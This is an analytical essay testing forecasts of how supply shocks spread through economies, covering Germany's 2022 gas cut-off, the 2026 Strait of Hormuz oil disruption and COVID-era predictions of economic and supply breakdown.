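Baqaee and Farhi add that firms in the same industry usually make products that can replace each other, whereas the products of different industries often can't. The failure of a single firm therefore tends to do less harm than Hulten's rule predicts, and the failure of a whole industry tends to do more. A common-mode failure that stops every glassworks at once is much more dangerous than one that stops only the largest. Baqaee and Farhi also find that bad shocks do more harm than good shocks of the same size do good, so an economy can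 suffer rare, very deep losses even if the shocks are moderate.

### What happened

Moll and colleagues compare July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the previous three years. The cut-off removed gas equal to 41 per cent of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries replaced 33 percentage points of this. Norway was the largest source, and LNG, most of it landed at Dutch, Belgian and French ports, contributed 13 points. Germany's own new terminals contributed little because the first opened only in mid-December. Germans also used 20 per cent less gas. The extra imports and lower consumption more than made up for the lost gas, and the surplus went into storage.

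In August 2022, before the final cut-off, a group including several authors of *What if?* had published a forecast of who would save how much:

| Users | Forecast saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 16% | 17% |
| Power stations | 45% | 2% |
| All | 25% | 20% |

The forecast for power stations was wrong because drought and repairs to French nuclear reactors left Europe short of electricity, so generators had to keep burning gas. The March forecast also greatly underestimated imports, allowing for only about 5 points of replacement gas. Moll told Brookings, an American research institute, that this had surprised him. The two errors partly cancelled out, but the economy outside the power stations still had to save less gas than *What if?* had assumed. The low losses are therefore partly the result of a smaller shock, and only partly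 evidence that the theory was right about substitution.

Even so, the evidence is fairly clear that the losses spread little beyond the energy-intensive industries. Production in those industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals, fell by close to 20 per cent, while other industries' output declined only slightly. Energy-intensive industries make up about 16 per cent of German industrial output, so their losses alone would have reduced the total by about 3 per cent. If every product had needed its inputs in fixed proportions, the total would have fallen by 26 per cent, as industry's gas use did. In the Netherlands, industrial gas use fell by almost 30 per cent while manufacturing output rose.

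German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022. It shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter, in the middle of the heating season, and then hardly changed over the next three quarters. The forecasts concerned the gap between output with and without a cut-off, which nobody can observe. A 12 per cent loss would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is absurd. But the growth figures don't show whether the loss was 1 per cent or 3, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown if the gas had kept flowing.

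Gas's share of national expenditure can be used to narrow the range roughly. It rose from about 1 per cent to about 4 per cent at its peak. In the CES formula, a fourfold rise in that share and a 20 per cent fall in gas use correspond to an elasticity of about 0.14 and a loss of about half a per cent of output. This estimate is crude because the peak was brief, while the savings in gas lasted for months. But at an elasticity of 0.05, gas would have taken up about 40 per cent of national expenditure, about ten times the actual peak.

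### Three firms

Moll and colleagues also describe 36 cases of adjustment. In the best-known case, BASF itself sharply cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main site in Ludwigshafen. It replaced the lost output with ammonia from its plants abroad, including in the United States, and from other producers. By July 2022 it was telling investors that the site could keep running on half its maximum gas demand.

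Glass had been a common example of an industry that could not adapt. In July 2022, the bottle maker Wiegand-Glas said it would be able to heat its melting tanks with light fuel oil. The sugar producer Pfeifer & Langen planned to halve its gas use in Germany, in part by switching two factories to oil so that a third could use their gas. Assessing each factory separately could easily miss this kind of rearrangement, because the third factory could not manage without gas.

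Moll collected these cases in a Twitter thread during the debate, and he was looking for firms that could adapt. Many entries record what a company said it could do, not what it later did. The cases are therefore weak evidence about German industry as a whole, but they do show that substitution was possible in several industries whose representatives had denied it. Some also show its limits. The screw manufacturer Würth needed up to a year to convert some of its ovens from gas to electricity, so a firm like that could not have switched in time if the gas had stopped suddenly in midwinter.

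### The weather and the extra months of gas

Mild weather was not the main reason Germany escaped, although it is a popular explanation. The winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the average of the previous four. Energy economists prefer to use heating degree days, which add up how far each day's temperature falls below 18°C. On that measure, 2022 was a little warmer than the long-term trend, and Moll and colleagues calculate that this saved 18 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas, about an eighth of the total reduction that year. The warm October helped less than it seemed to, because storage was already nearly full. James Hamilton, an economist known for his work on oil shocks, agreed in a published comment on the paper that weather was not the explanation.

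Besides the drought and the reactor repairs, there was the bad luck of a fire that closed a large American LNG plant for eight months and kept more than 100 TWh of gas off the world market.

The timing of the cut-off is a more serious objection. The pessimists had forecast what would happen if the gas stopped in the spring, but it kept arriving, in shrinking amounts, until the end of August. Still, Germany received only about 100 TWh of Russian gas after March, two-thirds of it in April and May, and finished the winter with about 160 TWh in storage. If the gas had stopped on 1 April and everything else had stayed the same, about 60 TWh would have remained at the end of the winter, or a quarter of storage capacity. Storage would not have run out before the winter either, because demand for gas is much lower in summer.

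Moll and colleagues consider the weather and the timing of the cut-off separately. By their figures, a year as cold as 2021 would have added about 61 TWh to demand. Together with the missing 100 TWh, that comes to 161 TWh, almost exactly what Germany had left in storage, although that reserve looks generous against either shock alone. A spring cut-off followed by a cold winter would have emptied the storage unless people had saved or imported more. They probably would have done both, since prices would have risen earlier and LNG tankers were waiting off Europe's coasts in October and November 2022 with nowhere to unload. Even so, Moll and colleagues accept that an earlier cut-off would probably have cost more.

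### Prices, subsidies and who paid

Governments did some of the adapting. Wholesale gas prices rose more than tenfold at their peak, and many European governments capped what customers paid. Germany's "gas price brake" instead gave households a discount based on their past consumption, so they still saved the full market price of any gas they didn't use. Suppose a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents each. Its bill would go from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would bring the bill down to €1,200, but the household would then save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. The German scheme paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 per cent of past consumption, or €1,040, however much the household used now. Its bill would be €1,460 if it used the same amount as before, and would fall by 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour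 it saved.

Tarek Hassan, the other published commentator, thought good policy was crucial and that caps and rationing elsewhere showed how things could have gone worse. If he was right, the limited spread of losses is evidence about a well-run response as much as about market economies in general. But the scheme doesn't explain all of the saving, because German households began using less gas than expected for the weather in March 2022, before most of them had seen a higher bill. Hamilton suspects civic duty played a part, and Moll told Brookings that duty and price are hard to separate in the data.

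Subsidies also shifted part of the bills to taxpayers, a cost that GDP doesn't measure. Germans as a whole grew poorer by paying foreign suppliers more for less gas, which need not reduce how much the country produces. These losses were considerable, but they resulted directly from higher gas prices, while the forecasts of 6 to 12 per cent were about lost production.

The CES formula also leaves out losses that spread through falling demand. Hamilton notes that it rules out a recession by assumption, because it holds labour and machinery at their normal levels. In earlier oil shocks, people kept buying fuel but bought fewer cars, so car workers lost their jobs although their factories had all the parts they needed. Moll and colleagues call this the biggest gap in the original analysis. Two later studies that included such effects put the largest losses at just under 3 per cent and at 3.4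 per cent, so the omission probably did not change the answer much. Hamilton agrees that the effect was small in 2022. Households can save money by turning down the thermostat, while commuters have to keep buying fuel, and gas takes a smaller share of spending than oil. The share also affects the formula's result, since doubling it to 2 per cent raises the estimated loss from 2.7 to about 4.5 per cent when gas is cut by 20 per cent.

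Hamilton attributes the mild outcome mainly to other countries sharing the adjustment. Before the war, Germany had passed much of its Russian gas on to its neighbours. Its monthly pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres, but its exports also fell sharply, so its net monthly loss was only about 2 billion. Those neighbours had to find other gas or use less, and demand across the European Union fell by 18 per cent. Georg Zachmann, Moll's co-author, told Brookings that the outcome would have been very different if member states had closed their borders to gas, as some had discussed.

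Europe also obtained LNG by outbidding other buyers. Asian imports fell by about 8 per cent in 2022, though it is unclear how much of this was due to price and how much to China's slow recovery from the pandemic. In the discussion of the paper, the economist George Akerlof raised the case of a world food shortage, in which rich countries would pay more and people in poor ones would go without. Substitution through trade works for buyers who can pay, and it works less well when a larger share of world supply disappears. The Strait of Hormuz disruption was a test of this for oil in 2026.

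### The judges and the later record

Moll and Schularick were assessing their own forecast, and they are open about which side of the debate they took. The risk of bias is limited because they published the forecast before the event, most of the figures come from official statistics, and Hamilton reached similar conclusions from a separate database of gas flows. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that they could not test whether output fell in industries whose own gas use had not fallen. They regarded this as the sharpest test of spread, but the German statistics office had not yet released 2022 figures for gas use by industry when they wrote.

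Hassan counted how often 190 German firms mentioned gas supply when they discussed risk on their quarterly calls with investors. Even in the third quarter of 2022, gas supply made up only about 2 per cent of mentions of risk, against nearly 8 per cent for inflation, and the concern was concentrated in utilities and basic materials. On 29 April, four weeks after Brudermüller's interview, BASF's managers told investors that they were preparing to replace gas where possible and could halve the company's use of it without stopping production. The calls aren't neutral evidence either, since executives who have reasons to alarm ministers also have reasons to reassure investors. But a firm that expected its customers and suppliers to fail would have had trouble leaving that out.

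Gas may also have been an easy case. Rebecca Freeman, another participant in the discussion, wondered whether industries with more complex supply networks would have coped as well. Benjamin Harris of Brookings contrasted gas with the recent shortage of semiconductors, which had held back car and electronics production and raised prices. Norwegian gas can replace Russian gas directly, but a car maker that runs out of a particular chip can't use a different one without redesigning the part, so its elasticity of substitution over a few months may be close to zero.

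German industry remained weak after the crisis. In mid-2023 energy-intensive production was still well below its pre-war level. Substitution itself explains part of this weakness. Importing ammonia from America keeps BASF's customers supplied but does not restore production at its Ludwigshafen plant. Zachmann pointed out that the worst-hit industries employ few people and add little value for the energy they use, which leaves governments to choose between subsidising them and letting them shrink.

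The data in Moll and colleagues run to autumn 2023, which is long enough to reject the fast cascade that Brudermüller and others described, in which the loss of gas would have pulled down the rest of industry within months. The data can't rule out a slower decline, in which chemical plants close for good and their customers gradually follow them abroad. Continued weakness alone would not show that this had happened, because German output had already been close to stagnant since 2019. A clearer sign would be if industries that buy heavily from chemicals, glass and metals shrank more than similar industries that don't.

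## Buffers, rerouting and reduced demand: the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Germany could replace most of its Russian gas because other countries had gas to sell. In 2026 the oil supply fell worldwide, so a country could buy more only if others pumped more, used less or drew on stored oil.

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil and refined fuel through it each day, a fifth of world consumption. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran began attacking ships, and most tankers stopped sailing. The flow averaged 2.7 million barrels a day in March, April and May, 17.3 million less than before the war, according to *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates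 the emergency oil stocks of its 32 member countries. No earlier disruption of the oil market was as large. The strait partly reopened in June after an interim agreement between the United States and Iran, but fighting resumed in July, and Iran was still attacking tankers in December.

### Stocks run out and new routes do not

An oil stock is a buffer, with a fixed number of barrels that people can use only once. A new shipping route or a lower need for fuel is a lasting adjustment, because it covers part of the shortfall every day it continues.

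A buffer of *B* barrels lasts *B*/(*L* − *A*) days, where *L* is the daily loss and *A* is the part of that loss covered by lasting adjustments. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release ever. That would last 23 days against the full loss of 17.3 million barrels a day, but 100 days if lasting adjustments covered 13.3 million of it. A stock that is small relative to the initial loss can therefore be enough if people use the time to find other supplies or to need less.

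Oil stocks can also stop supplying oil before they are empty, because pipelines and tanks need a minimum amount to work. The world had 8.2 billion barrels in storage when the war began, but much of that was never available for use. Global Issues' *The Oil Market Absorbed the War Shock, but Buffers Are Running Low*, published in July, warned that stocks were moving closer to this minimum.

### Where the missing oil went

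The responses that the IEA and others describe look more than sufficient. Most of the figures below come from the IEA's June account, and the Atlantic export figure comes from GTR's *Oil market faces further volatility as inventories shrink, IEA says*.

| Response | Million barrels a day | Type | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus the IEA had forecast for 2026 | 3.7 | Lasting, if output holds up | China's import cut |
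| Fall in world stocks | 3.8 | Buffer | Emergency release, exports, China's import cut |
| Emergency release, in May | 2.5 | Buffer | Fall in world stocks |
| Extra Saudi exports from the Red Sea port of Yanbu | 3 | Lasting | Little |
| Extra crude exports from the Atlantic basin | 3.5 | Mostly lasting | Fall in world stocks |
| Cut in China's crude imports | 4.6 | Both | Surplus, stocks, consumption |
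| Fall in world consumption, April to June | 5 | Lasting, if users can bear it | China's import cut |

These add up to about 26 million barrels a day, one and a half times the lost supply. The total is meaningless because it can include the same barrel several times. For example, a barrel sold from the US strategic reserve to a refinery in Asia counts towards the emergency release, the fall in stocks and the rise in Atlantic exports. China had been buying more oil than it used and storing the rest, so part of its import cut was the end of the stockpiling that had absorbed the surplus.

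A cleaner account starts from production, where each barrel appears once. People either burn the oil that producers supply or store it, so any fall in supply must equal the fall in consumption plus the change in what goes into storage. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) gives the IEA's estimate that supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. That can be divided as follows:

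- **Ending the build-up of stocks: about 1.3 million.** The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for January records that stocks grew at this average rate in 2025.
- **Drawing stocks down: about 2.4 million.** According to Financial News' *IEA says oil supply overtakes demand as North Sea Dated falls 32%* (2026), stocks at the end of September were 509 million barrels below their pre-war level, a fall spread over 214 days.
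- **Using less: about 4.3 million.** This is the remainder, and it lies between the falls in consumption that the IEA estimates for the second quarter (5 million) and the third (3.8 million).

The division is approximate, since the first figure is an average for the whole of 2025. It still supports Vijay Vaitheeswaran's argument in *Crude Calculations* (2026) that lower demand was the real cushion, although reserves and American shale oil got the credit. Stocks mattered most in the first months, when there had been little time to adjust. They fell by 3.8 million barrels a day in that period and much more slowly afterwards.

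Supply fell by 8 million barrels a day rather than 17 million, partly because of rerouting. Saudi Arabia used its cross-country pipeline to raise exports at Yanbu from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. The United Arab Emirates piped oil to Fujairah, a port outside the strait, and from April sent tankers along the Omani coast with their transponders off. By early June the country was exporting almost 85 per cent of its pre-war volume. Producers outside the Gulf pumped nearly 2 million barrels a day more than in 2025, according to Global Issues. The lull in the fighting also helped. Middle East output was 14 million barrels a day below normal at its lowest and 8.3 million below in July, Harvey (2026) reports.

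### The price forecasts

The best-known forecasts were about oil prices, not societal collapse. They are still forecasts of spread, because a shortage in the Gulf affects a haulier in Spain or a fishing boat in Kerala through higher prices.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Oil Crisis is About to Get Physical*, considered losses of 8, 12 and 16 per cent of world supply. He combined them with three values for the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1 per cent. He assumed that oil would have cost $65 a barrel without the war. If consumption has to fall by a fraction *q* and the elasticity is *e*, the standard formula gives a price of 65 × (1 − *q*)^(−1/*e*):

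| Price elasticity of demand | 8% less oil | 12% less oil | 16% less oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $99 | $123 | $155 |
| 0.15 | $113 | $152 | $208 |
| 0.1 | $150 | $233 | $372 |

In May, The Cipher Brief published a worst case of $370, close to the last figure in the table, and called it a stress test, not a prediction. It also said the world would have to cut consumption by about 11 million barrels a day, more than during the pandemic.

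Cargoes of North Sea crude for prompt delivery reached a record $144 a barrel in April. Brent futures, which are contracts for later delivery, never settled above $118.35, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026), and after the first spike crude mostly traded between $90 and $100. Consumption in the second quarter was about 5 per cent lower than a year earlier. For a 5 per cent cut, the formula gives $92 at an elasticity of 0.15 and $109 at 0.1, so the elasticities were reasonable. The most alarming figures were too high because they were calculated as if consumption had to fall by the full loss of supply, when stocks and other producers were partly covering it. This check is rough, since many governments held down fuel prices and some users cut back because they couldn't get fuel at any price.

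Marginal Revolution's *How much more will oil prices have to go up?* (2026) quotes the economist Robin Brooks, who saw no good reason in March to expect oil to reach $150 or $200 a barrel.

### A timetable and a warning

Brookings' *The timing of the impending crude crisis* (2026) distinguished buffers from lasting adjustments to estimate when the shortage would take effect. It covered only crude, whose flow through the strait had fallen from 15 million barrels a day to an estimated 1.5 million by May. Pipelines and the pre-war surplus could replace 6.4 million barrels a day indefinitely. Russian oil waiting on idle tankers would run out by the end of April, similar Iranian oil by the end of May, and the emergency release on 9 July. The world would then be short of 7.1 million barrels a day, about 16 per cent of its crude trade. The price could reach nearly $150 a barrel once traders expected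 this shortage.

The June agreement interrupted the timetable, so it cannot be judged a simple failure, but several of its entries were wrong in ways that matter for other forecasts. The emergency stocks lasted longer because governments released them more slowly. In late July the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said in *IEA Executive Director statement on oil markets* that governments had released about 290 million of the 400 million barrels. Vaitheeswaran notes that China's seaborne crude imports were down by more than 5 million barrels a day through June. That drop equals about 70 per cent of the predicted gap, and the timetable did not include it.

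The forecasters underestimated how much demand would fall, but they overestimated how much oil would be rerouted through pipelines. Brookings allowed for 5.7 million barrels a day of extra pipeline exports, slightly above the top of the 3.5 million to 5.5 million range for spare capacity in the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Exports through Yanbu, the main route, had risen by only about 3 million barrels a day by early June.

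Al Arabiya's *Oil market could hit 'red zone' in July-August, IEA chief says* (2026) reports Birol's warning on 21 May that, unless conditions improved, the market might be in a "red zone" by July or August. The June agreement was such an improvement, although nothing shows that his warning helped bring it about. Then the ceasefire failed. In August the IEA expected the third quarter to have the deepest deficit since 2021, at 1.8 million barrels a day. Prompt North Sea crude climbed to $136 on 8 October, and Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 6.24% This Week* (2026) puts Brent futures at $116.72 on 23 October, their highest since April. The market did come under strain, but the strain peaked a couple of months later than Birol had warned, with prices some way below $150.

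Optimists made mistakes too. In May, analysts expected the strait to reopen within weeks (Fortune, 2026). In June, the asset manager Fulcrum wrote in *A Post Mortem on the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026) that the closure had registered as "a manageable inconvenience", with Brent back below $80. Four months later, Brent was nearly $117. The IEA kept underestimating how far consumption would drop. In May it forecast a fall of 0.42 million barrels a day for 2026, according to S&P Global. It raised this to 1.1 million in June, 1.6 million in August and 2.7 million in November.

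Forecasters therefore expected the disruption to be shorter than it was, but many still overestimated the harm it would do. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) predicted in October that the world economy would grow by 3.1 per cent in 2026, after 3.5 per cent in 2025. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) reports that this was 0.1 points above the previous forecast. Like Germany's growth figures for 2022, the slowdown of 0.4 points doesn't measure the cost of the shock, especially as investment in AI was supporting growth in rich countries. But unless the last months of the year were far worse than the IMF expected, the world avoided a recession on the scale that a loss of this size seemed to threaten.

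Part of the explanation predates the crisis. A dollar of output now takes about half as much energy as in 1980, and oil's share of the world's energy has fallen from about half in 1973 to less than a third, according to the IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026). Earlier oil shocks had pushed governments and firms toward these changes, a lasting adjustment that took fifty years.

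### The position at the end of 2026

In October world oil supply exceeded consumption for the first time since the war began, and stocks grew by 52 million barrels. Total exports from the Gulf were still 26 per cent below their pre-war level, and crude exports were 18 per cent below. Many of these cargoes left with tracking signals off, in what BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) calls "dark crossings". The IEA forecast a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day for the fourth quarter, having earlier expected a deficit. Its members still had to deliver 71 million barrels of their emergency release by the end of February.

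AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026) reports that November shipments from the Gulf were slightly below October's but still above 80 per cent of normal, on preliminary figures, and that Brent settled at $91.63 on 4 December. Prompt North Sea crude had cost about $71 before the war. Oil prices had fallen since October partly because traders expected a weaker economy to burn less oil. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected it to gain 90,000.

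Total stocks were 462 million barrels below their pre-war level at the end of October, so the war had used up nearly all of the 470 million barrels added in 2025. It was lucky that the fighting did not start a year earlier, when the same withdrawals would have begun from a much lower level. The total also understates the problem, because October's increase was at sea, while stocks on land, already at their lowest since at least 2016, kept falling.

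### Diesel, cooking gas and the countries that could not pay

Crude oil is the easiest part of this market to replace, so its price did not reflect much of the crisis. Lorries run on diesel, which has to be refined. By the summer, attacks and blocked exports had shut nearly 3 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the Gulf, while Ukrainian attacks cut Russia's output of fuel. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for July describes refining margins at a four-year high while crude was getting cheaper. In mid-November diesel in Europe cost close to $180 a barrel, 77 per cent more than before the war.

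Refiners can adapt to a shortage, as they did with jet fuel. Before the disruption, Europe bought most of its imported jet fuel from the Middle East. During the disruption, American refineries made record amounts, European refineries turned more of each barrel of crude into jet fuel, and West African exports nearly doubled, mostly because of Nigeria's Dangote refinery. But a refinery that gets more jet fuel from a barrel generally gets less diesel, so easing a jet fuel shortage this way can cause a diesel shortage.

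Natural gas had no route around the strait. An attack on 2 March closed Ras Laffan in Qatar, the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant. By summer, extra LNG from other regions had replaced around three-quarters of the lost supply. Gas prices stayed well above their 2025 levels, and importers used less gas.

South Korea is the best example of a buyer that coped. Brooks's *Why did the Brent oil price not go to $200?* reports that in April the country's imports of oil and related products from Saudi Arabia were down 40 per cent on a year earlier, but its total imports were down only 8 per cent. Purchases from Canada rose by 174 per cent, at a price 86 per cent higher. Brooks concludes that the shock "just isn't that big". He is right about South Korea, but the oil that Korean refiners bought was no longer available to other buyers, and figures for one rich importer don't show who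 went without.

*How High Could Energy Prices Go?* (2026) reports that in March Pakistan asked its universities to teach remotely and Laos cut the school week from five days to three. India had a shortage of cooking gas because supplies meeting about two-thirds of its demand for liquefied petroleum gas were blocked, according to IntelliNews' *IEA calls Middle East oil shock "the largest supply disruption"*. The World Bank found that the war had widened Bangladesh's budget deficit and worsened its external balance. Fuel prices rose by nearly 50 per cent even in Nigeria, which exports oil. More than 80 per cent of countries are net importers, and the IMF points out that the most vulnerable had little money to protect households.

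"Reduced demand" thus includes both adaptation and further loss. World consumption falls when a Chinese commuter adapts by switching to an electric car, and also when an Indian family can't get a gas cylinder. Nobody has measured how much of the 4.3 million barrels a day that consumers stopped using belongs in each group. China's restraint was similarly mixed. The country drew on its reserves, burned more coal and promoted public transport, but it also restricted exports of refined fuel, which passed part of the shortage on to its customers abroad.

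### What could still go wrong

The rerouting depends on places that the same war threatens. Tankers that load at Yanbu for Asia normally leave the Red Sea through the Bab el-Mandeb strait, off Yemen, and Yemen's Houthis have been attacking Saudi energy facilities. If Saudi Arabia lost Yanbu's 5 million barrels a day and nothing replaced them, the cut in consumption would rise from about 5 per cent to about 10. With elasticities between 0.15 and 0.1, the formula gives $131 to $186 a barrel. Government stocks could soften this, since IEA members still held over a billion barrels in July, enough on paper to cover the loss of Yanbu for about 200 days. With land stocks this low, a second loss of that kind would test lasting adjustments far harder than anything in 2026 has.

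The favourable reading would also be wrong if the damage emerges slowly. Signs of this would include a deep contraction, as in Germany, in industries that depend on the heaviest users, or defaults in importing countries that weaken banks elsewhere. EconoTimes' *September Oil Rebound Fails to Close Diesel Supply Gap, IEA Says* (2026) reports that in October the IEA did not expect stocks to regain their pre-war level before the second half of 2027, so a verdict before then would repeat Fulcrum's mistake of judging too early.

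The effect on food may take longest to judge. More than 30 per cent of the world's trade in urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, normally passes through the strait. A farmer who can't afford urea in one season gets a smaller harvest in the next, and the oil figures for 2026 can't show how many farmers were in that position.

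## Pandemic forecasts of economic and supply breakdown

Substitution is harder in a pandemic than after a cut in gas or oil, which removes only one input. A pandemic takes workers from every industry at once, so a firm that might have filled a gap is short of staff too. Several forecasters in the 2000s expected a cascade for this reason, and COVID-19 tested some of their claims.

### What forecasters expected in the 2000s

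In *Beyond the debate about pandemic severity lies a critical business continuity issue*, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm warned companies of a "months-long shutdown of the global economy during even a mild pandemic". He was certain that a small interruption would set off "a cascade of damage", because firms no longer kept large stocks and relied on frequent deliveries from distant factories. His main example was insulin, which Americans mostly import, along with the needles to inject it. One American food company had counted 1,125 people on its health plan who depended on insulin. If shipments stopped, those people would fall ill and the company would lose staff who had never caught the virus.

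MacKenzie (2008), in *The end of civilization*, described a longer chain in New Scientist. In this scenario, lorry drivers fall ill, or stay at home out of fear or to look after children. Cities have about three days of food, hospitals have two days of oxygen, and coal-fired power stations have 20 days of coal. Diesel trains bring the coal, refineries make the diesel, and both refineries and coal mines need electricity, so a failure at any point could stop them all. Office workers could not work from home because the internet would not have enough capacity.

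MacKenzie had a deadlier disease in mind than COVID-19. She started from the 1918 influenza, which killed about 3 per cent of those who fell ill, and noted that H5N1 bird flu had killed 63 per cent of its known victims. COVID-19 is therefore only a partial test of her scenario. It is a much fairer test of Osterholm's forecast, because he said that severity would matter less than businesses supposed. He cited estimates of 7 million to 350 million deaths for the next pandemic, and the World Health Organization later put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million.

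### The claims against the record

Jon Lay, who ran emergency planning at ExxonMobil, told MacKenzie that the company could keep essential fuel flowing with a quarter of its staff away. It had not modelled losing half, which some researchers thought possible. In the United States, absences from illness alone stayed well below both levels. In early January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, 8.8 million Americans, about 6 per cent of people with jobs, were off work because they had symptoms or were caring for someone who did.

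Lockdowns kept far more people from working. In May 2020 British employers had almost 9 million staff on furlough, nearly a third of all employees. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (Pichler and Farmer, 2021) estimated that lockdown rules could stop 27 to 33 per cent of production in Germany, Italy and Spain. Fuel, power and food supplies continued at this level of absence because governments chose who stayed at home, closing hairdressers but exempting refineries. A virus that kept the same number of people away from work at random, or frightened refinery workers into staying at home, would have done more damage.

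The loop between coal, electricity and diesel never started, mainly because demand for all three fell. On 20 April 2020 some traders paid buyers to take American crude oil. Britain ran its grid without coal for 67 days that spring. MacKenzie was right that coal stocks were low, but they caused trouble during the recovery, when demand for electricity rebounded. In October 2021 Indian power stations had about four days of coal left.

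Road haulage also failed late and briefly. Britain ran short of lorry drivers in September 2021, partly because the government had suspended driving tests during lockdowns. Motorists then panic-bought fuel and emptied many petrol stations. Soldiers drove tankers for a few weeks, and the fuel shortage ended without the closures that Britain had nearly faced in 2000.

The internet kept running despite the increase in home working. In March 2020 Netflix and YouTube lowered their picture quality in Europe to free capacity, a minor loss for viewers. Networks were also far larger than in 2008, so the models MacKenzie cited may have been accurate for the networks of that time.

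Osterholm's best prediction, which he made to MacKenzie, was that hospitals would run out of oxygen before ventilators. Hospitals in Manaus, Brazil, ran out of oxygen in January 2021 and hospitals in Delhi that April, and patients died as a result. Osterholm had expected deliveries to stop, but the main problem in both cities was that patients needed several times the usual amount. India made a great deal of oxygen, much of it for industry and far from Delhi. The government diverted it to hospitals and sent it by rail, but a two-day buffer ran out before much of this could happen.

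His prediction about medicines was much less accurate. Trade in pharmaceutical products grew during the pandemic, and by July 2021 its cumulative value was 16 per cent above the 2019 pace, according to the OECD's *International trade during the COVID-19 pandemic*. Osterholm had also told firms not to count on vaccines for most of the pandemic. Rich countries began vaccinating within a year of the first reported cases, though people in the poorest countries waited much longer.

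Much of the world economy did shut down for months, as Osterholm expected, even though the pandemic was milder than the one in 1918. But governments shut it down to slow the virus. He had expected supply chain failures to cause the shutdown, and supply chains mostly kept working through it.

### An economic model that was too optimistic

MacKenzie also cites a 2006 study by the economists Warwick McKibbin and Alexandra Sidorenko. Its scenarios range from 1.4 million deaths and a loss of 0.8 per cent of a year's world output to 142 million deaths and a loss of 12.6 per cent. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people, roughly ten times the lower death toll and a tenth of the higher one. The corresponding economic loss would be about 3.2 per cent, roughly four times the lower estimate and a quarter of the higher one.

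The actual loss was about twice that. In January 2020 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 per cent that year. It shrank by about 3.1 per cent instead, a shortfall of more than 6 percentage points.

Deaths are a poor measure of the shock, however, because governments closed businesses to prevent them. Lockdowns increase economic losses and reduce deaths, so they make any forecast that ties losses to deaths look too optimistic. The 2006 study did not account for lockdowns on the scale of those in 2020. Its error was therefore mainly in estimating direct damage, and it provides little evidence of whether the study underestimated spread.

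### Forecasts made during 2020

In April 2020, with lockdowns already under way, the World Trade Organization (WTO) predicted that world trade in goods would fall by 13 to 32 per cent that year (UN News, 2020). By October it expected a fall of 9.2 per cent (UN Geneva, *Global trade amid COVID-19*, 2020). UNCTAD (2020), the UN's trade and development body, expected a fall of around 20 per cent. Goods trade actually fell by 5.3 per cent (Blenkinsop, 2021).

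The table lists these alongside forecasts of unemployment by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, of British output by the Bank of England and others, of world output by the IMF, and of hunger by the World Food Programme.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| World goods trade, 2020 (WTO) | April | −13% to −32% | −5.3% |
| World goods trade, 2020 (WTO) | October | −9.2% | −5.3% |
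| World trade, 2020 (UNCTAD) | Mid-2020 | About −20% | About −10%, goods and services |
| US unemployment, end of June (St. Louis Fed) | March | 32.1% | 11.1%, after a peak of 14.7% in April |
| UK output, second quarter (Bank of England) | May | −30% | −22.1% |
| UK output, second quarter (median forecaster) | May | −16.6% | −22.1% |
| World output, 2020 (IMF) | April | −3.0% | About −3.1% |
| World output, 2020 (IMF) | June | −4.9% | About −3.1% |
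| People in acute hunger, end of 2020 (World Food Programme) | April | 265 million | 155 million during 2020 |

Most of these forecasts were too pessimistic, but the table over-represents famous forecasts, and alarming forecasts are more likely to become famous. The median British forecaster was too optimistic by more than 5 points. The forecasts also went wrong for different reasons, only some of which concern propagation.

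The WTO's trade forecast is the clearest case of overestimated spread. As its economists explained in a column for the research site VoxEU, they first simulated the world economy under lockdowns of different lengths. In these simulations, three months of restrictions reduced output by 5 per cent and trade by 8 per cent, and a year of restrictions reduced them by 11 and 20 per cent. The economists then put the output figures into a second model, based on past trade data, which was usually more accurate over short periods. It predicted that trade would fall several times as much as output, close to the ratio of four to six seen in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. In 2020, trade fell less than twice as much as output.

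Lockdowns mainly stopped people eating out and travelling, whereas a banking crisis stops them buying cars and machinery, which often cross borders. *World trade thrives despite Covid-19 Pandemic* (2022), from the Dutch government research bureau CPB, attributes part of trade's strength to households buying goods instead of services. The WTO's economists knew that lockdowns would hit untraded services hardest, but their forecast still resembled a financial crisis. In a column, they called the two ends of their range "explorations of different possible trajectories", which would make it a pair of scenarios, but the column also concludes that the WTO "expects" a fall within that range.

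The Japan Times (2022) reports that trade fell by 15 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2020 but reached a record high by the first quarter of 2021. The OECD found that the mix of traded products changed as much in one year as it normally does in four or five.

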